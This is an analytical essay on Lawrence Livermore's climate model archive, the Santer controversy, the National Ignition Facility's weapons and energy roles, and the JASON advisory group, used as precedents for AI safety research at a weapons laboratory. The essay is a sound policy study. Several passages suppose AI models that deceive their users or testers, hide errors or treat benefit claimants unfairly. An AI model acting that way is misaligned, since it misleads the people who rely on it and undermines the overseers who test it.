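Livermore's climate research is a better guide than the genome research to what happens when a weapons laboratory hosts work with unwelcome conclusions. The genome researchers moved to a business park, and nobody objected to their findings. Livermore's climate researchers stayed at the laboratory and helped to show that people are warming the planet, which industry lobbyists and later the Energy Department's own leaders disputed. Their work centres on the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI), which has compared the world's climate models since 1989 and for many years distributed their results from Livermore.

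### How researchers compare climate models

A climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into a grid of boxes and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Many clouds are smaller than a box, so modellers have to approximate them, and each group does it differently. Two models can therefore predict different amounts of warming from the same rise in carbon dioxide. If each group has also designed its own experiment, nobody can tell why the answers differ.

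The remedy is to have every group run the same experiment. Potter, Bader and colleagues write in *Celebrating Two Decades of the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison* that the atmospheric scientist Robert Cess led the first organised attempt in 1984. Each group warmed and cooled the sea surface in its model by 2°C and calculated how the balance between incoming and outgoing radiation changed. The models disagreed widely, mostly because of clouds. In 1990, when the comparison covered 19 models, Cess and his colleagues pointed out that a single model could not have shown this with any confidence.

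A modern comparison has more steps. An international panel first designs the experiments, for example a simulation of the climate since 1850, and supplies the inputs, such as past greenhouse gas levels and volcanic eruptions. Each group runs the experiments with its own model on its own computer. It then converts the output to a common format with standard names and units, and places the files in a public archive, where anyone can download them and compare the models with each other and with measurements.

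The common format makes it easier to find the same data from different models. Lacinski, Liming and colleagues (2024), in *Automated, Reliable, and Efficient Continental-Scale Replication of 7.3 Petabytes of Climate Simulation*, give the example of a folder whose name identifies a German model, the historical experiment, the 27th run and the humidity of the air. A student who wants the same quantity from a Japanese model can change a few words in the name and doesn't have to contact the modelers.

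### A public archive at a weapons laboratory

Larry Gates, a climate modeller, proposed PCMDI to the Energy Department's civilian research office, now the Office of Science. The office agreed to fund it at Livermore, partly because the laboratory already had the computers and a group of atmospheric scientists. The weapons programme had contributed to both. Livermore had bought its early supercomputers to design bombs, and around 1960 Cecil Leith, who had worked on weapons calculations, used one to build an early model of the global atmosphere.

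PCMDI began with the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, in which every group gave its model the same observed sea temperatures. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) followed in 1995, for models that also simulate the ocean. George Boer, a Canadian modeller, recalled at PCMDI's twentieth anniversary that the groups had at first often been fiercely protective of their results. PCMDI credits itself with changing this, so that climate researchers now expect access to each other's output. Both accounts are favourable to the programme, but its user numbers support them. For the third phase of CMIP, PCMDI collected 31 terabytes of results and distributed them to more than 1,200 scientists, who wrote over 300 papers.

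The table leaves out duplicate copies. It combines figures from Potter and colleagues, Lacinski and colleagues, and ESIP's *The Next Generation Earth System Grid Federation* (2025), a presentation to a network of Earth-science data managers.

| Phase of CMIP | Data | Where researchers could get it |
|---|---|---|
| First, from 1995 | A few terabytes | Livermore |
| Third, mid-2000s | 31 terabytes | Livermore |
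| Fifth, from 2008 | More than 1,500 terabytes | A federation of sites, including Livermore |
| Sixth, from 2016 | More than 16,100 terabytes | About 20 sites, including Livermore until 2025 |

Harvey (2026) reports in *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling* that American groups contributed about 1,000 terabytes to the sixth phase and gained access to about 15,000 in return. The military uses some of that data to plan for floods and heat, but it draws on the same archive as everyone else, so this isn't a case of research bending towards a security user.

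Weapons computing had a clearer influence on Livermore's own modelling. The Energy Department used to co-sponsor a model at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a civilian centre in Colorado. In 2014 it launched a separate one, led by Livermore and now called the Energy Exascale Earth System Model (E3SM). Undark's *Earth Models Can Predict the Planet’s Future, But Not Their Own* (2025) says the department did so because it wanted to study how weather affects power supplies, and because it wanted a model that could use the enormous computers it was buying, many of them for weapons work. Still, the result was a finer-grained climate model that outsiders could also use, and its record-setting run in 2023 was on a civilian machine at Oak Ridge.

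### The attack on Ben Santer

In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Ben Santer, who had joined Livermore three years earlier, was lead author on the chapter that supported this conclusion.

Santer specialized in fingerprinting, a way to tell the causes of warming apart. A brighter sun would warm the atmosphere at all heights, while extra greenhouse gas warms the lower atmosphere and cools the stratosphere above it. Researchers run a climate model with one cause at a time, record the pattern each produces, and look for those patterns in real measurements.

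The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group that opposed cuts in greenhouse gases, accused Santer of "scientific cleansing". According to the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, critics also claimed that the chapter relied on just two of his own papers, though it drew on more than 130. Then, on 12 June 1996, the Wall Street Journal published *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (Seitz 1996). Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". Santer told Physics Today that Seitz had not contacted him or any other lead author first.

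Santer had changed the chapter late in the process. Santer (1996) explained that, in the October 1995 draft, it was the only chapter in the report with a summary at both the beginning and the end. After criticism that autumn, he removed the closing summary and moved about half of its content into another section. A reader who valued the other half could fairly ask why it was cut, but the chapter kept its long opening summary, and reviewers expect an author to tidy a draft in response to comments.

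Santer and 40 other scientists replied in the newspaper on 25 June. A copy of their letter on the website RealClimate marks the passages the editor cut. In July Seitz and another physicist, Fred Singer, repeated the charge and also accused Santer of suppressing evidence for political reasons. Santer replied again. The finding has held up better than the accusations. Santer points out in *Fingerprinting the Climate System* that fingerprinting contributed to work that won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics.

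There is little record of what Livermore's managers did in 1996, but they kept Santer on, and he worked there for another 25 years. Santer (2024) lists an Energy Department award in 2002, a Livermore fellowship in 2003 named after Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb physicist, and a department fellowship in 2005. All three came under President George W. Bush, who had rejected the Kyoto climate treaty. The awards suggest that the laboratory and the department wanted to keep him. But the first came six years after the attack, so they don't show whether anyone at the laboratory defended him at the time.

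### An invited speaker in 2021

Santer's relations with Livermore ended badly for a different reason. The laboratory invited Steven Koonin, a physicist who had worked for BP and in President Obama's Energy Department, to give a seminar on 27 May 2021 about *Unsettled*, his book arguing that climate science is much less certain than the public believes. Three days before the talk, Santer (2021) said in *Climate Denialism Has No Place at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* that managers had not adequately addressed his concerns and that he would therefore have no affiliation with the laboratory after he retired.

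Some reports made this sound like a resignation, including the Australian version of Gizmodo's story, *Top Climate Scientist Quits Government Lab After Denier Invited to Speak* (2021). The American version, *Top Climate Scientist Blasts Government Lab After Denier Invited to Speak*, is more accurate. Santer was already due to retire that September, and he gave up only whatever connection he might have kept afterwards.

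Livermore answered that differing technical opinions are part of science, that it had often invited speakers who disagreed with its staff, and that it stood by its climate research. This is a respectable defence of its openness, since nobody stopped Santer's research and he could publicly denounce his employer four months before he retired. He complained instead that the laboratory was helping to spread incorrect views and that Koonin was not a climate scientist.

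The weapons side may have played a part in the invitation. Daily Kos' *National Climate Lab Loses Trades Esteemed Scientist Ben Santer for Talk* attributes it to the head of the laboratory's Center for Global Security Research, which studies deterrence and other security policy. Daily Kos is a partisan blog, so this detail needs better support. Don Wuebbles, an atmospheric scientist who used to work at Livermore, told Gizmodo that most of the laboratory's work is on nuclear weapons and that many of its physicists don't know the details of climate science, so a misleading argument can sound reasonable to them. AI safety researchers could have the same trouble with colleagues who understand computers well but have never studied how a language model might deceive its testers.

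### The archive leaves Livermore

In 2022 the civilian office that paid for the archive asked for Livermore's holdings to be copied to Argonne and Oak Ridge, two Office of Science laboratories, to make the service more reliable and use their larger storage systems. Lacinski and colleagues copied 29 million files in 77 days. Livermore's storage was the slowest part of the system, at about 1.5 gigabytes a second, compared with up to 7.5 between the other two laboratories. The climate archive evidently did not have equipment to match Livermore's weapons computers.

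In spring 2025 CMIP announced that Livermore's part of the archive would close because its hardware was at the end of its life. It said that Oak Ridge and Argonne would take over the data and that nothing would be lost. On 29 July 2025 CMIP reported that the Livermore site had shut down.

On that same day the Energy Department published a report disputing mainstream climate science. Old disks are a more likely explanation for the closure than politics, because the copying had begun under President Biden, who supported climate research, and the closure was originally due in May. Politics could still have affected what happened next, because a department that wanted Livermore to remain a world centre for climate data could have bought new disks.

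### Words, budgets and staff

Other changes in 2025 were plainly political. Citing a local newspaper's account of an internal Livermore publication, Undark reported that the laboratory had been told to "reword or remove specific words and phrases," including "climate change," in its public communications. The laboratory declined to comment on the account or to give Undark interviews about E3SM, whose website had lost some information. NPR's *Energy Dept. tells employees not to use words including ‘climate change’* describes a similar list at the department's energy efficiency office, which does no weapons work.

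The order does not seem to have stopped scientists from publishing. In March 2026, *Environmental Research: Climate* published *Hosting downscaled decision-relevant community data products in ESGF2-US*, which five members of PCMDI helped write. The paper carries a Livermore release number, so the laboratory had processed it for publication.

Proposed budget cuts were the larger threat. For fiscal year 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut the department's Earth and environmental modelling from about $110 million to $30 million and to end all E3SM activities "involving climate". Yi Yao, a researcher in Zurich who has used the model to study irrigation, told Undark that it would be very hard to leave climate out because the atmosphere is part of the Earth system.

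Congress rejected most of this request, which would have cut the whole Office of Science by 14%. A year later the administration proposed a similar cut, according to Zhang (2026) in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*. The 2027 request would cut biological and environmental research by 54% and modelling by 76%, and close the department's network of atmospheric measuring stations. Livermore would lose about four-fifths of the money it still had for such research in 2026.

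A request can do harm even if Congress refuses it, because people with other offers may leave before the vote. *CMIP7 the next phase* (Durack, Taylor and colleagues, August 2024) set out plans for the seventh round of comparisons, with eight core experiments to evaluate the models and about 50 others. Paul Durack then worked at PCMDI. By March 2026 he was at a government department in Western Australia, and told Harvey that American leadership of the project had been "quite diminished" over the past year. His departure is little evidence about the staff as a whole, and he may have had other reasons to move. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, argued in Undark that the loss of people is the worst of the damage, since a senior scientist takes decades to train.

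Livermore's part in the seventh round is uncertain. Harvey could not determine in March whether the department would contribute simulations, set data standards or store results as it had before. Livermore scientist Sasha Ames is still one of three leaders of the team that coordinates the archive's sites, according to CMIP's *Climate Data Node Operations Team (CDNOT)*. So the laboratory still helps run the system, though it no longer hosts the main American copy.

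Schwägerl (2026) reports in *Why Germany is building an ark for US climate data* that Germany's climate computing centre in Hamburg, which holds 254,000 terabytes, is adding about 5,000 more for backups of American simulations. The scientists there want to protect American contributions to the next IPCC assessment, due in 2029, from interference by the Trump administration.

### What the new money pays for

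Livermore still studies the Earth system but describes the work differently. DanvilleSanRamon's *Livermore lab leading 10 projects under AI-focused Genesis Mission* (2026) lists one project that will use AI to improve high-resolution simulation of clouds, turbulence and the atmosphere. E3SM reports that its researchers, who come from several laboratories, are taking part in 13 of the 278 projects in the Genesis Mission's first phase.

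Nearly all of the 13 concern water, storms or clouds, and their planned forecasts cover weeks to years. None of the descriptions mentions long-term warming or its causes. The science is useful, and better cloud simulation would improve climate projections too. But none of the 13 has an obvious place for a scientist who wants to know how much of a heatwave is due to greenhouse gases.

The grants are also small compared with the $80 million cut to modelling that the administration proposed for 2026. Each is worth at most $750,000 and lasts nine months, so all 13 could bring in at most $9.75 million, to be shared with partners outside E3SM.

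### A rival report

A government can also deal with research it dislikes by turning to outside authors. For the department's July 2025 report, Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five people from outside the national laboratories, including Koonin. They argued that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that aggressive policies against it might do more harm than good.

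Eos (2026), the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, notes that the report came out the same day the Environmental Protection Agency proposed rescinding its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That finding is the legal basis for regulating them. More than 85 scientists, organised by Dessler and a colleague, answered the report with a review of over 400 pages. Common Dreams, a campaigning news site, quotes their verdict that the report was "biased, full of errors, and not fit to inform policymaking".

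Wright could commission a report with different conclusions, put the department's name on it and let another agency cite it, without changing anything Livermore had published. The scientists could criticize the report in such detail because the department had published it and the model results and measurements they needed were public.

### Weapons, politics or money?

No published account of PCMDI describes a climate result that Livermore withheld to protect nuclear secrets. The programme shared its data worldwide from a guarded site for more than 30 years. As with the genome, weapons designers had little reason to restrict the subject, and a civilian office paid for it. If the weapons mission did any harm, it was probably indirect, through slow storage and colleagues whom Koonin easily persuaded. Some researchers may have left results unpublished because they expected trouble, but the public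 record contains no evidence of this.

Pressure on Livermore's climate research came from an industry lobby and a few prominent physicists in 1996, and from the White House and the energy secretary in 2025. Climate research was no safer at civilian institutions. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) removed the word "climate" from the name of one of its laboratories. In December 2025 the White House said it intended to dismantle NCAR, and two months later the National Science Foundation said it would give NCAR's supercomputing site to another operator. NOAA, the government's weather and ocean agency, lost more than 2,000 employees in 2025, including some of its modellers. In early 2026 a climate scientist at Livermore was arguably more secure than one at NCAR, since nobody was proposing to close Livermore.

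Santer's career is encouraging for AI safety research that embarrasses a company. It suggests that if a Livermore group found that a popular commercial model deceives its users, and the developer's allies accused the group of rigging its tests, the researchers could keep their jobs. They might have to defend themselves without much help from the laboratory, though.

Research that embarrasses the government would be at greater risk. If the group found that a model used to decide benefit claims was treating people unfairly, officials could cut its budget, remove the word "fairness" from its website and commission another report from five more sympathetic experts. Scientific integrity rules might protect the wording of the finding, but they don't require Congress to fund the next study. Moving the group to a civilian laboratory wouldn't help much, because the same officials control both kinds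 of laboratory.

The two kinds of pressure could combine if the faulty model belonged to NNSA. The administration could not make 30 years of climate data secret, because copies already existed in Hamburg and elsewhere. It could much more easily classify an experiment on a model that helps design warheads, and say with some justification that the transcripts contain weapons information. Officials who were only embarrassed would then have a lawful reason to withhold the result, and outsiders could not tell whether the motive was embarrassment or security.

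AI safety research could also gain some protection by following the example of climate research. Safety groups in several countries could agree on a set of experiments, run them on the same public models, and put every result in a shared archive before anyone knew whether it would be welcome. If Livermore then had to leave, the others could carry on, as they are doing with the climate comparisons. This would not cover models that only the government can run, for which an independent check matters most.

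## Is the National Ignition Facility for weapons or for energy?

Livermore's climate researchers had a civilian sponsor and a subject that weapons designers could ignore. In contrast, NNSA pays for the National Ignition Facility (NIF), the giant laser at the same laboratory, from the weapons budget, mainly to study the physics of nuclear explosions. Much of the public knows NIF as a step towards clean electricity. Both descriptions are true, so NIF is a useful precedent for a programme that the government might call both AI safety and national security.

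### How a laser makes hydrogen fuse

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into a heavier one. NIF uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which combine to make helium and a neutron. The products weigh about 0.4% less than the ingredients, and the missing mass becomes energy. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be extremely hot and dense, and stay that way long enough to fuse.

In a NIF shot, 192 laser beams enter a gold cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser and heat its inner walls, which give off X-rays. The X-rays blow off the outer layer of a tiny capsule in the middle, and the recoil drives the rest of the capsule inward, crushing the frozen fuel. Fusion begins at the hot centre and spreads outward if the fuel traps enough of the energy. Only the fuel's own inertia holds it together, so physicists call the method inertial confinement fusion.

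The idea of igniting fusion with lasers is more than sixty years old. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, recalled at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that the physicist John Nuckolls first calculated that ignition would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy, but it took two million.

A hydrogen bomb also uses X-rays to compress fusion fuel, though its X-rays come from a fission explosion. GAO explains that matter at such extreme temperatures and densities generates most of a weapon's energy, so weapons scientists want to measure how it behaves. The neutrons from fusion, which carry about 80% of the energy from each reaction, are also useful for both energy and weapons research. A power plant would catch them in a thick blanket of material to make heat, and a weapons scientist can put plutonium in their path to see whether it survives.

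But the two uses need very different machines. Weapons scientists can learn a great deal from a few hundred carefully measured shots a year, and NIF averaged 337 a year between 2020 and 2024. A power plant would need about one million near-perfect capsules a day, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025), or roughly twelve shots a second.

### What Congress agreed to build

In the 1990s the Department of Energy gave Congress three reasons to build NIF: weapons research without nuclear tests, fusion energy and basic science. Weapons research came first, and the department's defence budget paid for the facility. The moratorium on nuclear testing made the case for weapons research much stronger.

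The department expected construction to cost about $1.1 billion and finish in the early 2000s. Work began in 1997, and two years later managers admitted that the project was far over budget. GAO blamed poor management at Livermore and weak oversight by the department. NIF opened in 2009 at a cost of about $3.5 billion. In 1993, Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas with no military purpose, as its costs grew. The collider was a much larger project, so the comparison is rough, but NIF's place in the weapons programme probably helped it survive.

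The next goal was ignition, which NIF's scientists define as getting more energy out of the fusion reaction than the laser delivers to the target. For fiscal year 2012, the Department of Energy planned to give 65% of NIF's shots to a campaign to achieve ignition, 20% to weapons physics, and 15% to basic science and other national-security work. The campaign ended in September 2012 without ignition, and the experiments did not match the computer models. NNSA then moved more of the laser's time to weapons physics while scientists worked out why.

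### The December 2022 shot and its electricity bill

Ignition came ten years later, in December 2022, when the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, according to heise online's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion*. That output would bring about nine litres of tap water to the boil. The record as of March 2026 was set in April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules of laser energy produced 8.6, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026).

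Target gain, the fusion energy divided by the laser energy, was about 1.5 in 2022 and 4.1 in 2025. It leaves out the electricity that runs the laser, which GAO puts at about a hundred times the energy that reaches the target. The 2022 shot therefore used around 205 megajoules of electricity and released about 1.5% of that as fusion energy. The record shot, in 2025, released about 4%.

Those figures are for heat, and a power plant has to sell electricity. The share of its electricity that a plant would get back from each shot is

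η × G × ε,

where η is the fraction of the electricity that reaches the target as laser light, G is the target gain, and ε is the fraction of the fusion energy that the plant turns back into electricity. For NIF's record shot, with η at 1% and ε at a plausible 40%, the answer is less than 2%. A plant with such a laser would need a gain of 250 just to break even. With a laser ten times as efficient it would need 25, and more than that to have anything to sell.

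Ignition is still an achievement. NIF's designers chose a laser that could produce very energetic pulses, and its efficiency hardly mattered to the sponsor because the value of a weapons experiment doesn't depend on the cost of electricity.

When the department announced the 2022 result, it said it would benefit both national defence and clean power, but much of the press coverage focused on power, and that emphasis has lasted. ABC7 San Francisco's *World's 1st fusion factory in Livermore aims to be clean energy source* (2026) is about Inertia, a company that hopes to supply the grid with power from Livermore's kind of fusion. The Council on Foreign Relations advertised its evening with Budil by asking whether the energy of the stars could "also power your home".

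Officials responsible for NIF's funding have usually said more plainly that it is mainly for weapons. After a promising shot in 2021, NNSA welcomed science that it needs "to modernise our nuclear weapons", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *US National Ignition Facility makes progress towards fusion ignition*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility tops 400 shots fiscal year 2016* gives NIF's "chief mission" as providing data for stockpile stewardship and lists energy security among its additional uses. The account that pays for NIF covers "atomic energy defense weapons activities", according to the legal wording in the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities* request for 2027.

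### Who gets to use the laser

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory divides NIF's time among four programmes: inertial fusion, high-energy-density physics for the stockpile, other national-security work, and "discovery science", which is open to outside researchers. None of the four is an energy programme, and the laboratory's *Governance Plan* puts the first two under stockpile stewardship. Its *National Ignition Facility* gives a full breakdown for fiscal year 2016.

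| Purpose, fiscal year 2016 | Shots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-energy-density physics | 165 | 40% |
| Inertial fusion | 146 | 35% |
| Discovery science | 38 | 9% |
| Developing new experimental capabilities | 35 | 8% |
| Other national-security work | 33 | 8% |

Outside researchers seem to get fewer shots than they once did. They had 44 in fiscal year 2015, about 12% of that year's total, according to a presentation by Herrmann (2015). Their current allowance is nominally 18 a year, about 5% of the recent average. Gatu Johnson (2026), in *NIF User Group Meeting and Discussion*, told fellow users that the facility was scheduling only 16 for fiscal year 2027. This latest cut is not a sign of a shift toward national-security work, because repairs will reduce every programme's shots by about a tenth. The larger fall since 2015 is harder to explain. Open experiments may have become more complicated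 and take longer, or other programmes may have taken the shots.

In a 2020 call for proposals, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explained how to apply for time on the laser. A scientist sends a letter of up to three pages describing the experiment and the equipment it needs. The laboratory reviews the letter for technical merit and national security, then invites promising applicants to write a full proposal, which goes through both reviews again. The best teams then present their plans to a technical committee. Foreigners may apply, and a successful team usually gets one to three days on the laser. A proposal about fusion has to succeed as fundamental science of interest to other fields, so a better power plant cannot be its only aim.

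Researchers who get time at the facility do work with no obvious military purpose. The 2026 projects listed in *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) include studies of the gas around black holes and the nuclear reactions inside massive stars. Gatu Johnson reported that the lead scientists praised the staff and the facility. But she said open science was "highly unlikely" to get its own ignition shots over the next few years, and advised users to look for ways to add their measurements to other people's experiments. According to the call for proposals, open science might also lose time if Congress significantly cut Livermore's fusion budget.

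### The power plant that waited for ignition

Livermore tried to develop a power plant. In 2008 it began promoting LIFE (Laser Inertial Fusion Energy), a design that would fire more than ten times a second, and it hoped to have a first plant running in the 2020s. The plan depended on NIF reaching ignition by its 2012 deadline. NIF missed the deadline, and the laboratory ended the project in 2013. LIFE had lost its main technical argument, and no energy agency had committed to paying for it. Those problems were enough to end it without pressure from weapons work.

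A National Academies committee reported on inertial fusion energy the same year. The committee thought the possible benefits justified including it in the country's energy research, but advised the government to wait for ignition before setting up a coordinated national programme. This was sensible advice about an unproven technology, but it meant that the energy programme had to wait almost ten years for a result from a weapons facility.

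After the 2022 shot, the Office of Science started funding inertial fusion research. In December 2023 it announced $42 million over four years for three research hubs, one of them led by Livermore. The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences* request for 2027 would expand the hubs but cut the total civilian fusion budget from $805.7 million to $755.3 million. Most of that budget goes to magnetic fusion, which uses a magnetic field to confine a thinner fuel for longer. The cut comes mainly from ITER, the international magnetic fusion reactor in France. The Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026) adds $10 million for a new Office of Fusion to coordinate the work.

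Almost all of Livermore's fusion funding comes from the weapons account. In 2026 the laboratory received $518.0 million for inertial fusion from that account, about 39 times the $13.4 million it received from the civilian fusion programme, according to the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026).

Private companies are now investing in inertial fusion too, but they still work with NNSA, the weapons agency. In August 2026, NNSA signed an agreement to collaborate with Pacific Fusion as the company broke ground on a research and manufacturing campus in Albuquerque, Sandia's home city (NNSA 2026). The company wants to sell electricity and NNSA wants fusion explosions much larger than NIF can produce, so one machine might serve both purposes.

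### An upgrade for the stockpile

NIF is wearing out. Debris has damaged its optics, and in fiscal year 2025 the laboratory lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while it made repairs. Brunton attributed the damage partly to late funding for refurbishment.

NNSA also plans to make the laser more powerful. The builders left room for seven amplifiers in each beamline but installed only five. The upgrade would add the other two and raise the laser's energy to 2.6 megajoules, which should produce fusion yields above 30 megajoules. In 2023, NNSA estimated that the upgrade would cost $200 million to $300 million, but GAO reported in September 2025 that the estimate had grown to between $470 million and $1 billion. Brunton expects the improved laser to start work in 2032 if the upgrade is funded.

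When NNSA (2026) approved the project in April, it said the purpose was to assess and modernise nuclear weapons, and did not mention power plants. A yield of 30 megajoules would still be only about 12% of the electricity the shot used. The agency's longer-term goal is a facility that can produce more than 200 megajoules, to study weapons physics that no existing machine can reproduce.

The laboratory has already used ignition to help assess a particular warhead, the W87-1. In October 2025, a shot that yielded 3.6 megajoules bombarded small plutonium samples with neutrons, including one from an old W87-0 pit and one from a newly made W87-1 pit. The experiment helps scientists judge whether the W87-1 would still work after exposure to radiation from another nuclear explosion.

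### How laser fusion came out of secrecy

Foreign astronomers can apply to use NIF because the government released much of the science it depends on. Livermore published the basic idea of compressing fuel with lasers in 1972. But using X-rays inside a metal cylinder resembled a hydrogen bomb too closely, so most of the details remained Restricted Data. American scientists could not discuss them freely even when researchers in Japan and Germany were publishing similar work.

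In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary declassified most of the laboratory research as part of a wider campaign for openness. Livermore's scientists could then publish the calculations behind NIF's target design, and outside physicists could check them. Universities could train students in the subject without first getting them clearances. The later research hubs and private companies would have been much harder to start without this published work. The government kept information about the weapons themselves and some of the computer codes secret, so scientists can use the same laser for both open and classified experiments.

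NNSA had its own reasons to welcome this. In its 2015 budget request, the Department of Energy argued that open fusion research supports deterrence because other countries' scientists can judge the quality of American work. It also cited recruitment. These are good reasons for a weapons agency to publish, but they apply only while publishing helps the agency. A civilian researcher would therefore want a firmer guarantee of being able to publish.

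### Was energy a cover story?

Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group near Livermore, argues that NIF mostly serves weapons research, and that even its energy and basic science projects may strengthen the staff and facilities that weapons work uses. Supporters of the deterrent describe NIF similarly. In *Inertial Confinement Fusion Key America's Nuclear Deterrent*, Heinrichs, Creedon and Remler write that inertial fusion, often discussed as a future energy technology, is also central to maintaining the stockpile, and they want the government to invest more in it for that reason.

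Officials did not hide NIF's weapons purpose. In its budget request for 2011, the Department of Energy called the weapons programme "one of the earliest motivations" for inertial fusion research, and it had put weapons first when it asked for NIF in the 1990s. The energy purpose was also real. Livermore spent five years on LIFE, a planned laser fusion power plant, and ignition at NIF showed that a laser could ignite fusion fuel, which every design for such a plant depended on.

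A milder version of the charge is more convincing. Energy gave NIF much of its popular appeal, while the weapons programme supplied the money and set the priorities. A taxpayer who knew NIF only from reports about clean power would greatly overestimate how much energy research it did. But no civilian agency had offered to build a laser of that size, so energy researchers probably got their answer sooner than they would have without the weapons programme.

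NIF's main purpose was weapons research from the beginning, so it did not bend in the sense used here. Energy research benefited when both fields needed the same experiment.

### If a programme were both AI safety and national security

Suppose Livermore opened a $100 million centre to find out whether AI models deceive their users, funded in the same proportions as its fusion research. About $97 million would come from the weapons account and pay for checking models that help engineers design warheads. The other $3 million would pay for work on the models that everyone else uses. Newspapers could accurately report that the government was spending $100 million on research into AI deception without mentioning that nearly all of it was for weapons work.

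The public would get some benefit from AI safety research funded for weapons. A method that reveals when a model is hiding an error might work on a commercial chatbot as well as on a weapons model, just as ignition was useful to people designing power plants. But NNSA would have little reason to pay for making the method practical for civilians, which would be the equivalent of developing the efficient laser and cheap capsules that a power plant needs. A weapons laboratory with only one model to check can manage with a test that takes six experts a year, but a hospital or a regulator needs a test that it can afford, that its own staff can run, and that still works when the developer replaces the model a few months later.

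Outsiders would therefore learn very little about the centre's mission from its name. They would learn more from which budget account funds it, what purpose officials give when they approve new equipment, and how much computing time is set aside for outside researchers. NIF's record suggests that what researchers can use that time for also matters. NIF's outside users get a small number of ordinary shots and almost no chance of an ignition shot of their own. AI researchers with similar access could study older models but not the most capable one, where the dangers that concern them are most likely to appear.

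## How independent is outside scientific advice to defense agencies?

JASON, a group of a few dozen academics with security clearances, has answered technical questions for the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies since 1960. Its members can examine secret weapons work, unlike academic users of the National Ignition Facility, who work only on its open side. Some of JASON's answers have weakened the case for programmes that the agencies wanted. If part of an AI safety programme had to be secret, a group like JASON would be an obvious candidate to check it.

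### Who belongs to JASON, and who pays

About 20 physicists set up JASON themselves, and the group still chooses its own members. Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, describes the members as mostly eminent academics who join at the invitation of JASON's managers and can stay as long as they like. The government's only say in the choice is that it can refuse someone the security clearance every member needs. JASON had about 70 members in 2026, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a copy of a Pentagon contracting notice.

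An agency that wants a study from JASON has to ask a specific technical question. For example, JASON will work out whether a satellite could detect a missile launch, but not advise on whether to build it. The members spend about six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, where officials brief them, often on classified material, and they debate the problems and write their reports.

Officials gave Finkbeiner an imaginary example of why an agency might pay for outside advice. The agency's favourite technology does not work, but its own science board is too polite to say so and recommends more research. The director suspects as much and asks JASON. In a real case, JASON found that a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electric current, could not realistically be made small enough for a tank, and the Pentagon ended the army's programme.

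Agencies pay JASON through MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the government and manages the group under a Pentagon contract. Other agencies order their studies through the same contract, so one Pentagon office can cut JASON off from nearly all its customers.

The agency that pays for a study also decides whether to publish it. Finkbeiner estimated that half to three-quarters of the studies are classified, and agencies have withheld unclassified ones too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019) reports that the Department of Agriculture refused to release a study on estimating crop production, and that the department's lawyers cited an exemption protecting officials' internal deliberations. The Pentagon used the same exemption to withhold most of a 2009 study of defense science, then released it on appeal with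 a memorandum calling it "one perspective" among several, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2010).

### The 1995 study of nuclear testing

While President Clinton was deciding what kind of test ban to seek, the Department of Energy asked JASON whether small underground explosions would help keep the existing weapons reliable. Some officials and members of Congress wanted a treaty that allowed explosions of up to 500 tons of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb.

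The first stage of a modern weapon, called the primary, contains the plutonium pit and a little fusion gas that boosts the explosion. A 500-ton test is just large enough to show the gas igniting. Supporters of such tests argued they could show whether a primary with newly made parts still worked.

In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) accepted much of this argument but recognized that it would require tests to continue indefinitely. The laboratories will have to remake parts for as long as the weapons exist, and a test in 1996 can't show whether a primary remade in 2020 will work. A treaty that allowed these tests would no longer be a complete ban. Drell and colleagues thought it more important to inspect ageing weapons closely and to give each primary more energy to spare, for example by replacing its gas more often. They found no persuasive case for much smaller tests,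 with nuclear yields below the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

Four of the fourteen authors had spent their careers at the weapons laboratories, so opponents could not easily dismiss the study as the work of outsiders. Another author, Richard Garwin, had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. Garwin (1995), in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing*, describes how the conclusions became public. They were unclassified, but the Department of Energy owned them and had not yet cleared them for release. On 4 August a senator read out an excerpt, out of context, to support spending $50 million on the smallest tests. The department then made the full text public by giving it to another senator. A week later Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size.

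Policy followed the advice, though the laboratory directors had also assured Clinton that they could manage without tests. The study gave the laboratories something in return by calling for steady funding of stockpile stewardship, a programme JASON had reviewed for the department a year earlier. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, a critique written for Tri-Valley CAREs, Mello (1995) objected that JASON was too close to the department to be independent, and that the department had not asked which stewardship projects were essential or worth their cost. The second objection is more serious, because even completely honest advisers can leave a sponsor's main assumption unexamined if they answer only the questions they are given.

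### Two attempts to end the contract

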